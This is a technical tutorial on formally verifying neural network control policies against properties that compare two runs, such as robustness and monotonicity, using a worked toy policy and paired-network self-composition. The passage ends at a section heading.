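# Verifying neural network policies by comparing two runs and splitting the property into solver queries

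## Policy networks, two-run properties and what a verifier answers

Neural network verification means proving, by computer, how a trained network behaves on every input in a given range. A verifier reasons about the whole range at once, so it covers the infinitely many inputs that testing on a sample leaves out.

Much of the work on neural network verification checks one output at a time, such as whether a slightly altered image still gets the same label. For networks that control equipment or software, some properties compare two outputs. An example is whether a video player's controller can lower the picture quality when the measured connection speed rises slightly. A standard verifier cannot check this directly because it takes a single network and a fixed condition on its output. One remedy is to join two copies of the network into a single model and split the question into smaller queries,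 each for a fixed pair of decisions.

### The policy network

A policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to what it does next. A policy network is a neural network that implements this rule. It takes numbers describing the current state and outputs one score for each available action. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) call these scores logits, whether the network was trained to estimate future reward or to produce probabilities. One of the policies they study, Pensieve, picks the bitrate for the next few seconds of a video stream. Its 25 inputs include recent throughput, recent download times and the amount of video in the buffer. It has six logits, one for each bitrate from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second.

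A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Each layer's output is the next layer's input. In a ReLU network, each layer's activation function is either the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), or the identity, which is used mostly at the output. A ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so for any given input each ReLU unit is either on or off. If you fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear function of its input, and exact verifiers rely on this constantly.

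The last step is the argmax, which selects the action with the highest logit. Logits can tie, so Bollig defines the argmax as a set and takes its lowest-numbered member.

During training, many policies explore by sampling actions from their output probabilities. After deployment, they usually take the most probable action instead. Zangooei and colleagues find that agents in computer systems and networking mostly do this, which keeps their behaviour reproducible, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes neural policies in the same way. This makes verification easier because "the action at x" then has a definite meaning. The verifier can also work with the logits directly and skip softmax, the exponential function that turns them into probabilities, because softmax preserves order and the largest logit therefore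 gives the largest probability. Properties that mention the probability itself still require softmax. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) checks such properties using a linear approximation of softmax, because the leading verifiers did not support the function itself.

### A toy policy with three actions

A policy small enough to work out by hand will supply the numbers from here on. Its input is a single number x between 0 and 3.8, which one can read as measured throughput. Its actions, in rising order, are low, mid and high. It has two hidden units,

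h1 = ReLU(x − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x − 3),

and three logits,

low = 1, mid = h1, high = 2·h1 − 4·h2 − 1.5.

The second input is x + s, where x is the first input and the slack s is between 0 and 0.2, so the network has to give meaningful outputs for inputs up to 4.

The unit h1 turns on at x = 1 and h2 at x = 3, which gives three linear pieces. Up to x = 1 both units are off, the low, mid and high logits are 1, 0 and −1.5, and low is the largest. Between 1 and 3 the low logit stays at 1, the mid logit is x − 1 and the high logit is 2x − 3.5. Mid reaches low at x = 2, and high overtakes mid at x = 2.5, where 2x − 3.5 = x − 1. Beyond 3, h2 contributes with a weight of −4, so the high logit becomes 8.5 − 2x and falls as x rises. It meets the mid logit where 8.5 − 2x = x − 1, at x = 19/6, or about 3.17.

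| Input | Low logit | Mid logit | High logit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | low |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | x − 1 | 2x − 3.5 | low |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1 | x − 1 | 2x − 3.5 | mid |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1 | x − 1 | 2x − 3.5 | high |
| 3 to 3.17 | 1 | x − 1 | 8.5 − 2x | high |
| 3.17 to 4 | 1 | x − 1 | 8.5 − 2x | mid |

Raising x must never lower the action. The switches at 2 and 2.5 raise it, but the one at 3.17 lowers it, which is the fault a verifier should find. At x = 3.1 the mid and high logits are 2.1 and 2.3, so the action is high; at x = 3.2 they are 2.2 and 2.1, so the action drops to mid. With a slack of at most 0.2, the first input of any pair that violates the requirement must lie between about 2.97 and 3.17, roughly a twentieth of the range. All this can be read off a table for a network with two hidden units, but the smaller of the two Pensieve networks that Zangooei and colleagues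 analysed has 27,142 parameters.

### What a verifier answers

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, and queries a solver for an allowed input that violates the property. If such an input exists, it is a counterexample and the query is feasible. If the solver establishes that none exists, the query is infeasible and the property is proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each specification file defines a counterexample and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies the file.

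To check that the toy policy's high logit never exceeds 2.6, the verifier runs a query for an x at which it does. The logit is −1.5 for x up to 1, rises to 2.5 between x = 1 and x = 3, and then falls. These cases cover every x and none contains a violation, so the claim is proved. If the limit were 2.4, the query would be feasible, with x = 3 as a counterexample.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for an answer of "infeasible". So when two tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, lose 150 for a wrong one, and score zero for a timeout or an "unknown".

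A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use the terms slightly differently. They require a sound verifier to be right both when it reports a property as proved and when it reports it as violated, and they call a verifier complete if it always terminates.

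A verifier that is sound but incomplete returns "unknown" when its reasoning is too coarse for the query. Suppose it bounds the toy policy's hidden units separately for x from 0 to 3.8. Then h1 can be as large as 2.8 and h2 as small as 0, which puts the high logit at no more than 4.1. That bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 2.6, because the two extremes never occur at the same x. A timeout means that the method reached its time limit, though it might have finished if given longer. Zangooei and colleagues allow 600 seconds per query and record every timeout as unknown. In either case the property is neither proved nor disproved, and an unknown should not count as even weak evidence of safety.

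The proviso about exact arithmetic matters because computers evaluate networks with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the numerical details of a run can determine whether a point very close to the boundary of a property counts as a counterexample.

### Why exact answers can be expensive

For ReLU networks, an algorithm can always find the answer. Bollig shows this by translating the network into formulas of linear arithmetic over the real numbers, a logic in which every statement can be decided by a procedure. The difficulty is running time, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a suitable certificate for a "yes" answer, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. No known algorithm is fast on all such problems, and few people expect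 one to be found.

The certificate is a list of which ReLUs are on. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that once the list is fixed, the network and the conditions become a set of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. The solver still has to find the right list. The toy policy has two ReLUs and so four conceivable lists, one of which (h2 on, h1 off) cannot occur. With n ReLUs there can be up to 2^n lists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, lists per network.

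Katz and colleagues show hardness by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause lists three alternatives and holds if at least one of them does. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) is 1 if any of the three values is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU computes "or". Negation is 1 − q. The network adds up the clause outputs, and the sum is n exactly when all n clauses hold. A fast method for deciding whether the network can output n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

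Network inputs are real numbers, though, so a constraint has to keep them near 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and require its value to lie between 0 and ε. An input of 0.5 gives 0 and is wrongly accepted. (Requiring the value to be exactly ε would exclude such inputs, since within [0, 1] only 0 and 1 attain it.) Sälzer and Lange found that the original argument mishandled the step from real numbers to true and false, and that it set no limit on the number of digits in its certificate, a guessed input. They fixed both problems, and the theorem still holds.

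Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide, provided they can be deep. Restricting the input region doesn't help much either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness for every region that contains an open set, which includes any box with some width in each dimension. They study the complementary problem of proving a property for all inputs, so they state their result as coNP-hardness. Capping the number of ReLUs makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but the exponent depends on the cap.

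All of this concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues could ignore many of the ReLUs in their experiments, and policy networks in systems and networking tend to be small. But checking a property of two decisions requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs and squares the maximum number of activation patterns.

### Point properties and symbolic properties

According to Zangooei and colleagues, earlier verification work on networking policies could check only point properties, which start from one concrete input and a known action. For Pensieve, one such property is that the bitrate should not be 4,300 kilobits per second when the buffer holds at most one segment and recent throughput equals a low value that the user specifies. Another kind of point property is that small disturbances to a fixed state do not change the action the policy takes there.

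A symbolic property covers a region of states. For example, for every state in Pensieve's operating range, if measured throughput rises slightly and nothing else changes, the bitrate should not fall by more than a set number of levels, called the tolerance. Whoever writes the property doesn't have to pick individual states or know the right bitrate for each one. Not needing the right bitrate matters a good deal for policies trained by reinforcement learning, because they don't come with labelled examples as image classifiers do, and an expert would have to invent reference cases one at a time.

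The toy policy shows how a short list of test cases can miss a fault. The action never drops at the points 0.4, 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4 with any slack up to 0.2, but a test at x = 3 would catch the fault. Trying more points is reasonable for a policy with one input but cannot realistically cover the input space of a policy with 25. Zangooei and colleagues found faults by searching regions, including one in CMARS, a policy that allots radio capacity to groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded state, changing inputs scaled from 0 to 1 by at most 0.001 was enough to move the allocation from 3 units to 29.

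A region can also include states that never arise in practice. A proof over the region is still valid, because a property that holds on the whole region also holds on the states that do arise. A counterexample has to be checked, since it may use states that don't. If it does, the user can narrow the region and run the query again.

A symbolic property makes a wider claim than a point property, but the action is no longer known beforehand. To check a point property, one runs the network at the fixed input, reads off the action, and uses the solver to check whether another logit can exceed that action's logit at a nearby input. These conditions are a few linear inequalities. With a symbolic property, the largest logit depends on x, so one cannot write a particular logit into the inequalities, and existing verifiers do not accept an argmax as an ordinary constraint.

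### Why no single run can refute the property

Boetius and Leue trace the difference to the reference point. If the input x and its class are fixed, one execution at a nearby input shows whether the property fails. For example, if we already know that the toy policy selects high at x = 3, a single run at 3.2, which returns mid, refutes the property.

If the action at 3.1 is not given, a run that returns mid at 3.2 does not show a violation, because the policy may also select mid at 3.1. More generally, any single run is compatible with the property, because a policy could return that run's action for every input, and such a policy never lowers its action when x rises. Showing a violation takes two runs, such as high at 3.1 and mid at 3.2.

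Requirements of this sort are called hyperproperties. A trace property holds or fails for each execution of a system separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of trace properties, which allows it to constrain a system's executions together. The paper's motivating cases come from security. In one simple sense, a program keeps a secret if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same visible output, so no single run can show a leak. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes k-safety as the absence of a bad interaction between any k executions. The secrecy rule and the toy policy's requirement are therefore both 2-safety properties. Some hyperproperties require that some further run exist, so a finite set of runs may not be enough to refute them. Comparing two decisions of a policy does not involve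 this requirement.

Athavale and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers. Robustness around one given input is an ordinary safety property, while robustness over all inputs is a 2-safety property, for which a counterexample is a pair of executions. For a long time, the competition's tools had no standard way to receive such a pair. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the common specification language could not express a property that applies the same network more than once, and that a version that could was not released until 2026.

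## Stating the property as a comparison of two runs

Most requirements that link two decisions of a policy fit one form. Zangooei and colleagues write it as

for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, X is the region of inputs, and lᵢ and uᵢ limit the slack in dimension i. The comparison function f turns the two actions into a single number, which must not exceed the tolerance d.

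The formula does not specify a correct action. Similarly, software testers who have no correct answer to test against can use metamorphic testing, which Mazouni and colleagues describe as checking a relation between several runs. For example, a program that adds two numbers should return the same result for (a, b) and (b, a), whatever that result is.

### Choosing the region, the slack, f and d

The toy policy shows how much the verdict depends on these four choices. Its actions are numbered 0 for low, 1 for mid and 2 for high. In the robustness rows below, f is the size of the change in action, and in the monotonicity rows it is the drop from the first action to the second.

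| Property | Region | Slack | d | Verdict | Violating pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0 to 3.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | fails | low at 1.9, mid at 2.1 |
| Robustness | 0 to 3.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 1 | holds | none |
| Robustness | 0 to 3.8 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 1 | fails | low at 1.95, high at 2.55 |
| Monotonicity | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | fails | high at 3.1, mid at 3.2 |
| Monotonicity | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | holds | none |
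| Monotonicity | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | holds | none |

The policy has one real fault, the drop from high to mid at 3.17, and only the fourth row exposes it.

In the last row, the region is too small. The second input never exceeds 3.1, so the proof is valid even though the fault is still there. When a policy has many inputs, a region that covers most of each input's range can still be a small fraction of the full volume. Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a sender puts data onto a network, has nine inputs in the version that Zangooei and colleagues analysed. Keeping the middle 70% of each input's range leaves 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the full volume. All three of their Aurora properties hold on that 4% but fail on the full region.

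The formula also requires x to lie in X, but not x + s. The inputs of CMARS, the radio policy, range from 0 to 1, so with a slack of 0.01 the second copy can receive 1.01. If inputs outside the range make no sense, the formula must also require x + s to lie in X.

If the slack bounds are too tight, the property in effect compares a state with itself, and almost any policy passes. If they are too loose, it flags sensible behaviour, as in the third row, where throughput rises by 0.6 and the policy rightly moves up two levels. For a robustness property, the size of the measurement noise is a reasonable guide to how large the bounds should be.

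Choosing f requires an assumption about what the differences between actions mean. Pensieve's bitrates are 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second. If f counts levels, a fall from 1,850 to 300 is as bad as one from 4,300 to 1,200, although the second is twice as large in kilobits per second. If the actions have no order, subtracting one from another is meaningless. Zangooei and colleagues leave that case to future work.

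A large d hides faults, as the fifth row shows. The formula does not count a change of exactly d as a violation. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues set d to three levels, but their queries count a drop from 720p to 240p, which is exactly three levels, as a violation. In effect, they checked the formula with d = 2. Their proofs also hold for d = 3, but some of the violations they found might not be violations at d = 3.

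### Robustness, monotonicity and other instances

For robustness, every slack runs from −ε to ε, f(y, z) is |y − z|, and d is positive. The aim is to keep measurement noise from causing large changes in the action.

For monotonicity, only one feature moves. To require that the action not fall when feature i rises, one lets sᵢ run from 0 to εᵢ, fixes the other slacks at zero and takes f(y, z) = y − z, the size of the drop. (Zangooei and colleagues print z − y in their general definition. With "at most d", that limits how far the action may rise. On the toy policy it would flag the correct switch from low to mid and pass the fault at 3.17. In their Aurora property the order is right.)

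One of their Pensieve properties is the throughput rule from the previous section. Another is that more video in the buffer should not lower the bitrate. For CMARS, the slack lets the input decrease instead. If the signal quality of a group of users gets worse, the group's allocation should not shrink, because each unit of radio capacity now carries less data.

A property can also let several features change at once. In CMARS, several inputs represent demand from other groups, including the number of Internet-of-Things devices and the average traffic of other users. Zangooei and colleagues let all of these inputs rise by up to ε and require that the allocation not grow by more than the tolerance. Because each slack can be zero, the property also covers cases in which only one input rises. Someone who expects a congestion controller to slow down only when packet loss and latency rise together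 would have to set the lower bounds of both slacks above zero.

Some properties need a condition on the history. Suppose a policy sets its sending rate from the last k bandwidth measurements, with x₁ the most recent. Lower bandwidth should normally mean a lower rate, but if the earlier measurements had been climbing steadily, one low reading may not justify a cut. We can exclude those cases by removing every history with xₖ < xₖ₋₁ < … < x₂ from X. The remaining histories satisfy at least one of the inequalities xₖ ≥ xₖ₋₁, xₖ₋₁ ≥ xₖ₋₂, …, x₃ ≥ x₂, so they form a union of k − 2 pieces instead of a single box. Each piece is the original box with one added linear inequality.

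The second run can also use a different policy π′, such as a simple baseline that engineers already trust. With zero slack and f(y, z) = |y − z|, a violation is a state in which the two policies make very different decisions. Suppose a cautious baseline for the toy problem chooses low below 2 and mid from 2 upwards. The toy policy chooses high between 2.5 and 3.17, one level above the baseline, and agrees with it everywhere else. A comparison with d = 0 therefore flags the stretch between 2.5 and 3.17, where choosing high may be good behaviour, and the drop at 3.17 appears only as a return to agreement. A violation shows that the policies differ, but someone still has to judge which is right.

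### Continuous actions: Aurora

At each step, Aurora's network takes in three statistics from each of the last three steps: the latency relative to the lowest latency seen so far, the share of packets acknowledged, and whether latency is rising or falling. The network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ of 0.5, and Aurora draws a continuous action a from that distribution. If a is positive, Aurora speeds up by multiplying its sending rate by 1 + αa, where α is a scaling constant. If a is negative, it slows down by dividing the rate by 1 − αa.

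If a larger share of packets is getting through, Aurora should not switch from speeding up to slowing down. Zangooei and colleagues let the acknowledgement inputs rise by at most 0.01 and compare the two means. They count a violation when the mean is at least μ in the base run and at most −μ in the perturbed run, where μ is half the standard deviation, or 0.25.

They also express this in the general form, with f(y, z) = y − z, d = 2μ and the first mean at least μ. The two versions are not equivalent, because means of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by more than 0.5 but both make Aurora speed up. Only the separate bounds on the two means capture a reversal.

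If the draws are independent and their means are exactly μ and −μ, a flagged state has about a 48% chance of an actual reversal, which means speeding up in the first run and slowing down in the second. Each draw has the expected sign with probability Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and 0.69² is about 0.48. Zangooei and colleagues give about 40%, which would require a μ of about 0.34σ. Their property is therefore slightly stricter about what counts as a violation than their estimate implies. Two means of zero would give a 25% chance, and means further from zero than μ and −μ would give more than 48%.

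The margin also allows some reversals. For example, a mean can fall from 0.2 to −2 without violating the property, because the first value is below 0.25. The second property makes the same comparison when the latency ratio falls. The third is a robustness property in which all nine inputs may shift slightly in either direction, with a separate check for each direction of reversal.

### Confidence in place of a tolerance

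The classes of an image classifier usually have no order, so f can only record whether the two answers match. If the property requires a match for every pair of nearby inputs in a connected region, only a network that gives the same answer throughout the region can satisfy it. Any other network has a decision boundary in the region, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. For example, the toy policy would fail at 1.999 and 2.001.

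Athavale and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a condition on confidence, meaning the softmax probability of the chosen class. For a threshold κ, they require

if x and x′ are close and the confidence at x is above κ, then the class at x equals the class at x′.

At a boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 or more therefore excludes the boundary. Two inputs are "close" if each numerical feature differs by no more than that feature's limit. A fairness variant of the definition requires the two inputs to differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and be close in everything else.

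To approximate softmax for their solver, Marabou, they first rewrite the probability of class i as sigmoid(zᵢ − L), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), zᵢ is the class's logit and L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. With n classes, L lies between the largest of those other logits and that logit plus ln(n − 1). Taking the upper end gives an estimate that is never too high. They then replace the sigmoid with 35 straight segments. If δ is the largest error of the segments, the confidence is off by at most

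(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

The first term is zero with two classes, about 0.17 with three, and about 0.38 with six, as in Pensieve. Proving the property for κ requires lowering the threshold in the query by this error, and the soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5. The method therefore could not prove the property for a policy with six actions at thresholds below about 0.88.

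They tested four small networks, with up to 50 neurons each. A network that rates credit risk (German Credit data) had counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7, and a search found that the lowest provable threshold was 0.75. The networks that predict income (Adult data), passing the bar exam (Law School data) and reoffending (COMPAS data) were robust for thresholds above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

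The fairness results were worse for COMPAS. Changing gender produced counterexamples at every threshold. For ethnicity, the solver took almost three hours to prove fairness at a threshold of 0.999. Running the network on a counterexample to a lower threshold gave a true confidence of 0.969, so the network is unfair below that level. Because of the softmax error, it is unknown whether the network is fair between 0.969 and 0.999.

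In a 2026 follow-up, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues argue that the original condition is often too strict. Suppose a network calls an image a dog with 95% confidence and, after a small change to the image, calls it a cat with 60%. If users reject answers below 80% confidence, the change would do no harm. Their symmetric version of the condition counts a violation only when both answers are above the confidence threshold.

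Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks the difference between the two runs through the network, and it proved properties of networks with up to 500 ReLUs. On a particle-physics classifier with an input change of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.8, it proved the symmetric property in 58 seconds but timed out after two hours on the original one. In several cases where TwoSafe had a proof, the 2024 method reported counterexamples, all of which were spurious on inspection. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also uses global robustness as its example of a property that compares runs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the confidence condition complicates both specification and verification.

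A confidence threshold can hide real faults in a policy. Suppose the toy policy's input can move by up to 0.2 in either direction. At κ = 0.5 the original property fails, because the policy chooses high at x = 3 with a confidence of 0.55 and mid at 3.2. The symmetric version already holds at that threshold, since high has more than half the probability only up to about 3.07, and mid only from about 3.28. At κ = 0.56 the original version holds as well. The threshold then excludes the drop at 3.17, which is a real fault, along with the harmless switches at 2 and 2.5. Where actions have an order, a monotonicity property with d = 0 distinguishes the fault from the harmless switches, because an upward switch never violates it.

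### Disagreement between separately trained policies

Comparing two policies on the same input can also help judge how they will behave outside their training conditions. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) assume that good decision rules resemble each other, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. They train several networks on the same task, changing only the random seed, and look for any that disagree with the rest.

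For each pair of networks, the method computes the smallest α such that the two outputs differ by at most α everywhere in the chosen region. This is the general formula with zero slack, two policies and an unknown d. The method finds α by bisection, using the solver at each step to check whether the outputs can differ by at least the midpoint value. A network's score is its average α against all the others. The method drops the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

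In Cartpole, where a network balances a pole on a moving cart, 16 networks were trained on a short track, and the region was then extended to cover a much longer track. Eleven of the 16 did badly there, and the method kept three of the five good ones. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the method removed all four failures and kept five of the 12 good networks. Among 16 Aurora networks, it removed all nine failures and kept three of the other seven.

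The conference version, *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), introduced the method. The 2024 version added a test on networks that learn to sum two numbers. The outcome was the same, but this test was easier because the pool consisted of the five best and five worst networks.

It also tested whether cheaper methods could replace the solver. Gradient attacks, which look for the largest disagreement by following the slope of the output difference, matched the solver on only 56 of 120 Cartpole pairs. They found a smaller disagreement on 61 pairs and failed on three. Selection based on the attacks' results kept bad networks. Selection based on random sampling also kept some in Mountain Car and Aurora.

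Related work had measured how often networks disagree rather than the largest amount by which they can disagree. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) trained two networks on the same data with different seeds and used their rate of disagreement on unlabelled data to predict how well they generalize. The method also worked on many, though not all, kinds of data from outside the training distribution.

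Low disagreement suggests that networks are correct but does not prove it, because networks trained in the same way can share a mistake that comparing them will not reveal. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing about correctness and assumes a problem has one good solution. If two strategies work equally well, the method may discard the less common one.

### Policies that pass trivially and states that never occur

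A policy that always chooses the same action satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property but is useless. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this, and they apply the properties to policies that already earn high rewards in training, where a violation can reveal overfitting or another training weakness. This is reasonable as long as someone checks the rewards. Comparing the policy with a competent baseline would also expose a constant policy.

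Trivial passes seem to occur in practice. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 exempts very few inputs. The Adult and Law School networks of Athavale and colleagues passed at such thresholds, which suggests that their answers hardly change with the numerical inputs. The Adult network's 77% accuracy also suggests this, because about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always giving that answer would score almost as well.

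With a confidence condition, a policy can also pass by having low confidence. Dividing all the toy policy's logits by ten leaves every action the same but keeps the confidence at or below 0.39. The property then holds at κ = 0.5 because it no longer applies to any input. Athavale and colleagues reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that correcting confidence levels is a separate field of research. But if a policy takes the argmax, the size of the logits has no effect on its behaviour, so the property should not depend on it.

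The opposite complaint is that X includes states that never occur. This is a particular problem for Pensieve and Aurora, whose inputs include recent history. Each policy's earlier decisions helped shape that history, so a box-shaped region contains many combinations that the policy would never have produced. Including these states does not weaken a proof, which also covers every sequence of states that stays within X, but it can produce unrealistic counterexamples. Zangooei and colleagues suggest removing these counterexamples by tightening the bounds on the input or the slack. Each exclusion needs its own justification, or the user may remove real states just because the policy does badly in them.

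Both states in a pair can also be realistic while the change from one to the other isn't. Pensieve reads both the throughput and the download time of recent segments, and throughput is roughly a segment's size divided by its download time. A property that raises throughput and holds download time fixed therefore compares segments of slightly different sizes, instead of the intended slower and faster connections. The property would describe the intended comparison better if it let download time fall as throughput rises.

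## Building the paired network

The paired network contains two copies of the policy, so evaluating it once performs both runs. Software verification applies the same technique, called self-composition, to programs. Athavale and colleagues apply it to neural networks, where it turns a property of two executions of the policy into an ordinary property of one execution of the paired network.

### Two copies of the policy

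The paired network contains two copies of the policy. It takes x and s as inputs, feeds x to one copy and x + s to the other, and outputs both sets of logits. Zangooei and colleagues link their two copies in this way. For any x and s, the paired network outputs exactly the logits that the policy would give in two separate runs.

Suppose the policy's layers have weight matrices W₁, W₂ and so on. The pair's first layer reads x and s stacked into one vector, and its later layers read the units of both copies stacked in the same way:

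```
first layer:  [ W₁   0  ]     later layers:  [ Wₖ   0  ]
              [ W₁   W₁ ]                    [ 0    Wₖ ]
```

The lower row of the first matrix computes W₁x + W₁s, which equals W₁(x + s). The later matrices are block-diagonal, with zeros outside the two blocks, so neither copy's units affect the other's. Each bias vector appears twice.

For the toy policy this gives four hidden units. Primes mark the perturbed run.

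| Hidden unit | Weight on x | Weight on s | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| h1′ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h2′ | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The six logits read these units with the following weights.

| Logit | h1 | h2 | h1′ | h2′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| mid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| high | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| low′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| mid′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
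| high′ | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −1.5 |

At x = 3.1 and s = 0.1, the hidden units are 2.1, 0.1, 2.2 and 0.2. The base logits are 1, 2.1 and 2.3, and the perturbed logits are 1, 2.2 and 2.1, so a single evaluation of the paired network shows the drop from high to mid.

The pair has twice as many ReLUs and outputs as the policy, and up to twice as many inputs. Pensieve passes each of its six input features through a separate layer of H units, joins the results, and passes them through one more layer of H units before the six logits, for a total of 7H ReLUs. Setting H to 64 gives a parameter count within half a percent of the smaller Pensieve network's 27,142, so that network probably has about 448 ReLUs.

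| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy policy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Toy pair | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pensieve, H = 64 | 25 | 448 | 6 |
| Pensieve pair, every slack free | 50 | 896 | 12 |
| Pensieve pair, only the buffer's slack free | 26 | 896 | 12 |
| The same, with unaffected layers shared | 26 | 576 | 12 |

The weight matrices of the later layers grow faster than this. Each has four times as many entries as the original, half of them in the zero blocks. A tool that keeps the copies as two separate branches doesn't have to store those zeros.

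### The slack or the second input

One can also make the second input x′ a free input in place of s and require x′ − x to stay within the slack bounds. Athavale and colleagues do this in Marabou by duplicating every variable and constraint, so that the second copy has its own inputs, and then limiting the distance between the two sets. With x and x′ as inputs, even the first layer is block-diagonal.

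The two versions describe the same pairs, but the regions have different shapes. With x and s, the toy region is a box, 3.8 wide and 0.2 high. With x and x′, it is a thin slanted strip in which x′ lies between x and x + 0.2. The smallest box around that strip runs from 0 to 3.8 in x and from 0 to 4 in x′, and the strip fills only 5% of it. Most pairs in the box, such as x = 3.8 and x′ = 0, are irrelevant to the property. A solver that starts from a box and ignores the link between the inputs would therefore find many false violations with x and x′, so x and s are the better choice for it.

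### Zero slack, limited ranges and different networks

Slack entries that a monotonicity property fixes at zero are removed from the inputs, along with their columns in the first layer. For the rule that more video in the buffer should not lower Pensieve's bitrate, only one slack entry remains. Zangooei and colleagues also assume that all six bitrates are available for the next segment, which fixes six of the 25 base inputs. That leaves 19 base inputs and one slack entry to vary.

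In most networks this removes inputs but no ReLUs, because every first-layer unit takes every input and so must be duplicated. In Pensieve, however, five of the six first-layer groups don't take the buffer level as input, so they compute the same values in both runs and the paired network needs only one copy of them. This lowers the estimate from 896 ReLUs to 576. A general-purpose script that copies the whole network would not make this reduction.

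Requiring x + s to stay in range as well cuts a corner off the input box. The toy policy avoids this by stopping X at 3.8, 0.2 short of the limit of 4, but this leaves pairs such as 3.9 and 4 unchecked. Extending X to 4 and adding the constraint x + s ≤ 4 would include them, provided the solver accepts linear constraints on its inputs.

If it doesn't, one can carry x + s past the hidden layers with a skip connection, make it an extra output, and constrain it there. LinearizeNN, a verification competition benchmark involving an aircraft taxiing controller, does the same. Its output limits depend on the input, which the old query format could not express, so its designers copied the inputs to the output with a skip connection, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

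Another option is to clip the second input to 4 − ReLU(4 − x − s), which is the smaller of x + s and 4. Clipping only shortens the slack, so if the slack bounds include zero, the property still covers the clipped pair and no pair is lost. However, each clipped limit requires one more ReLU.

When the two networks differ, the second block of each matrix holds the second network's weights. With zero slack, both networks take the same input x, so the pair has no more inputs than either network alone. The cautious baseline from the previous section chooses low when x is below 2 and mid when x is above 2. The logits 1, ReLU(x − 1) and 0 reproduce this baseline with a single ReLU, except for the tie at exactly 2. Pairing it with the toy policy gives a network with one input, three ReLUs and six outputs.

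If one network has fewer layers than the other, extra layers can pad it by passing its hidden values along unchanged, because a ReLU doesn't change values that are already zero or positive. The padding is unnecessary if the file format allows branches of different lengths.

### A layer that outputs differences

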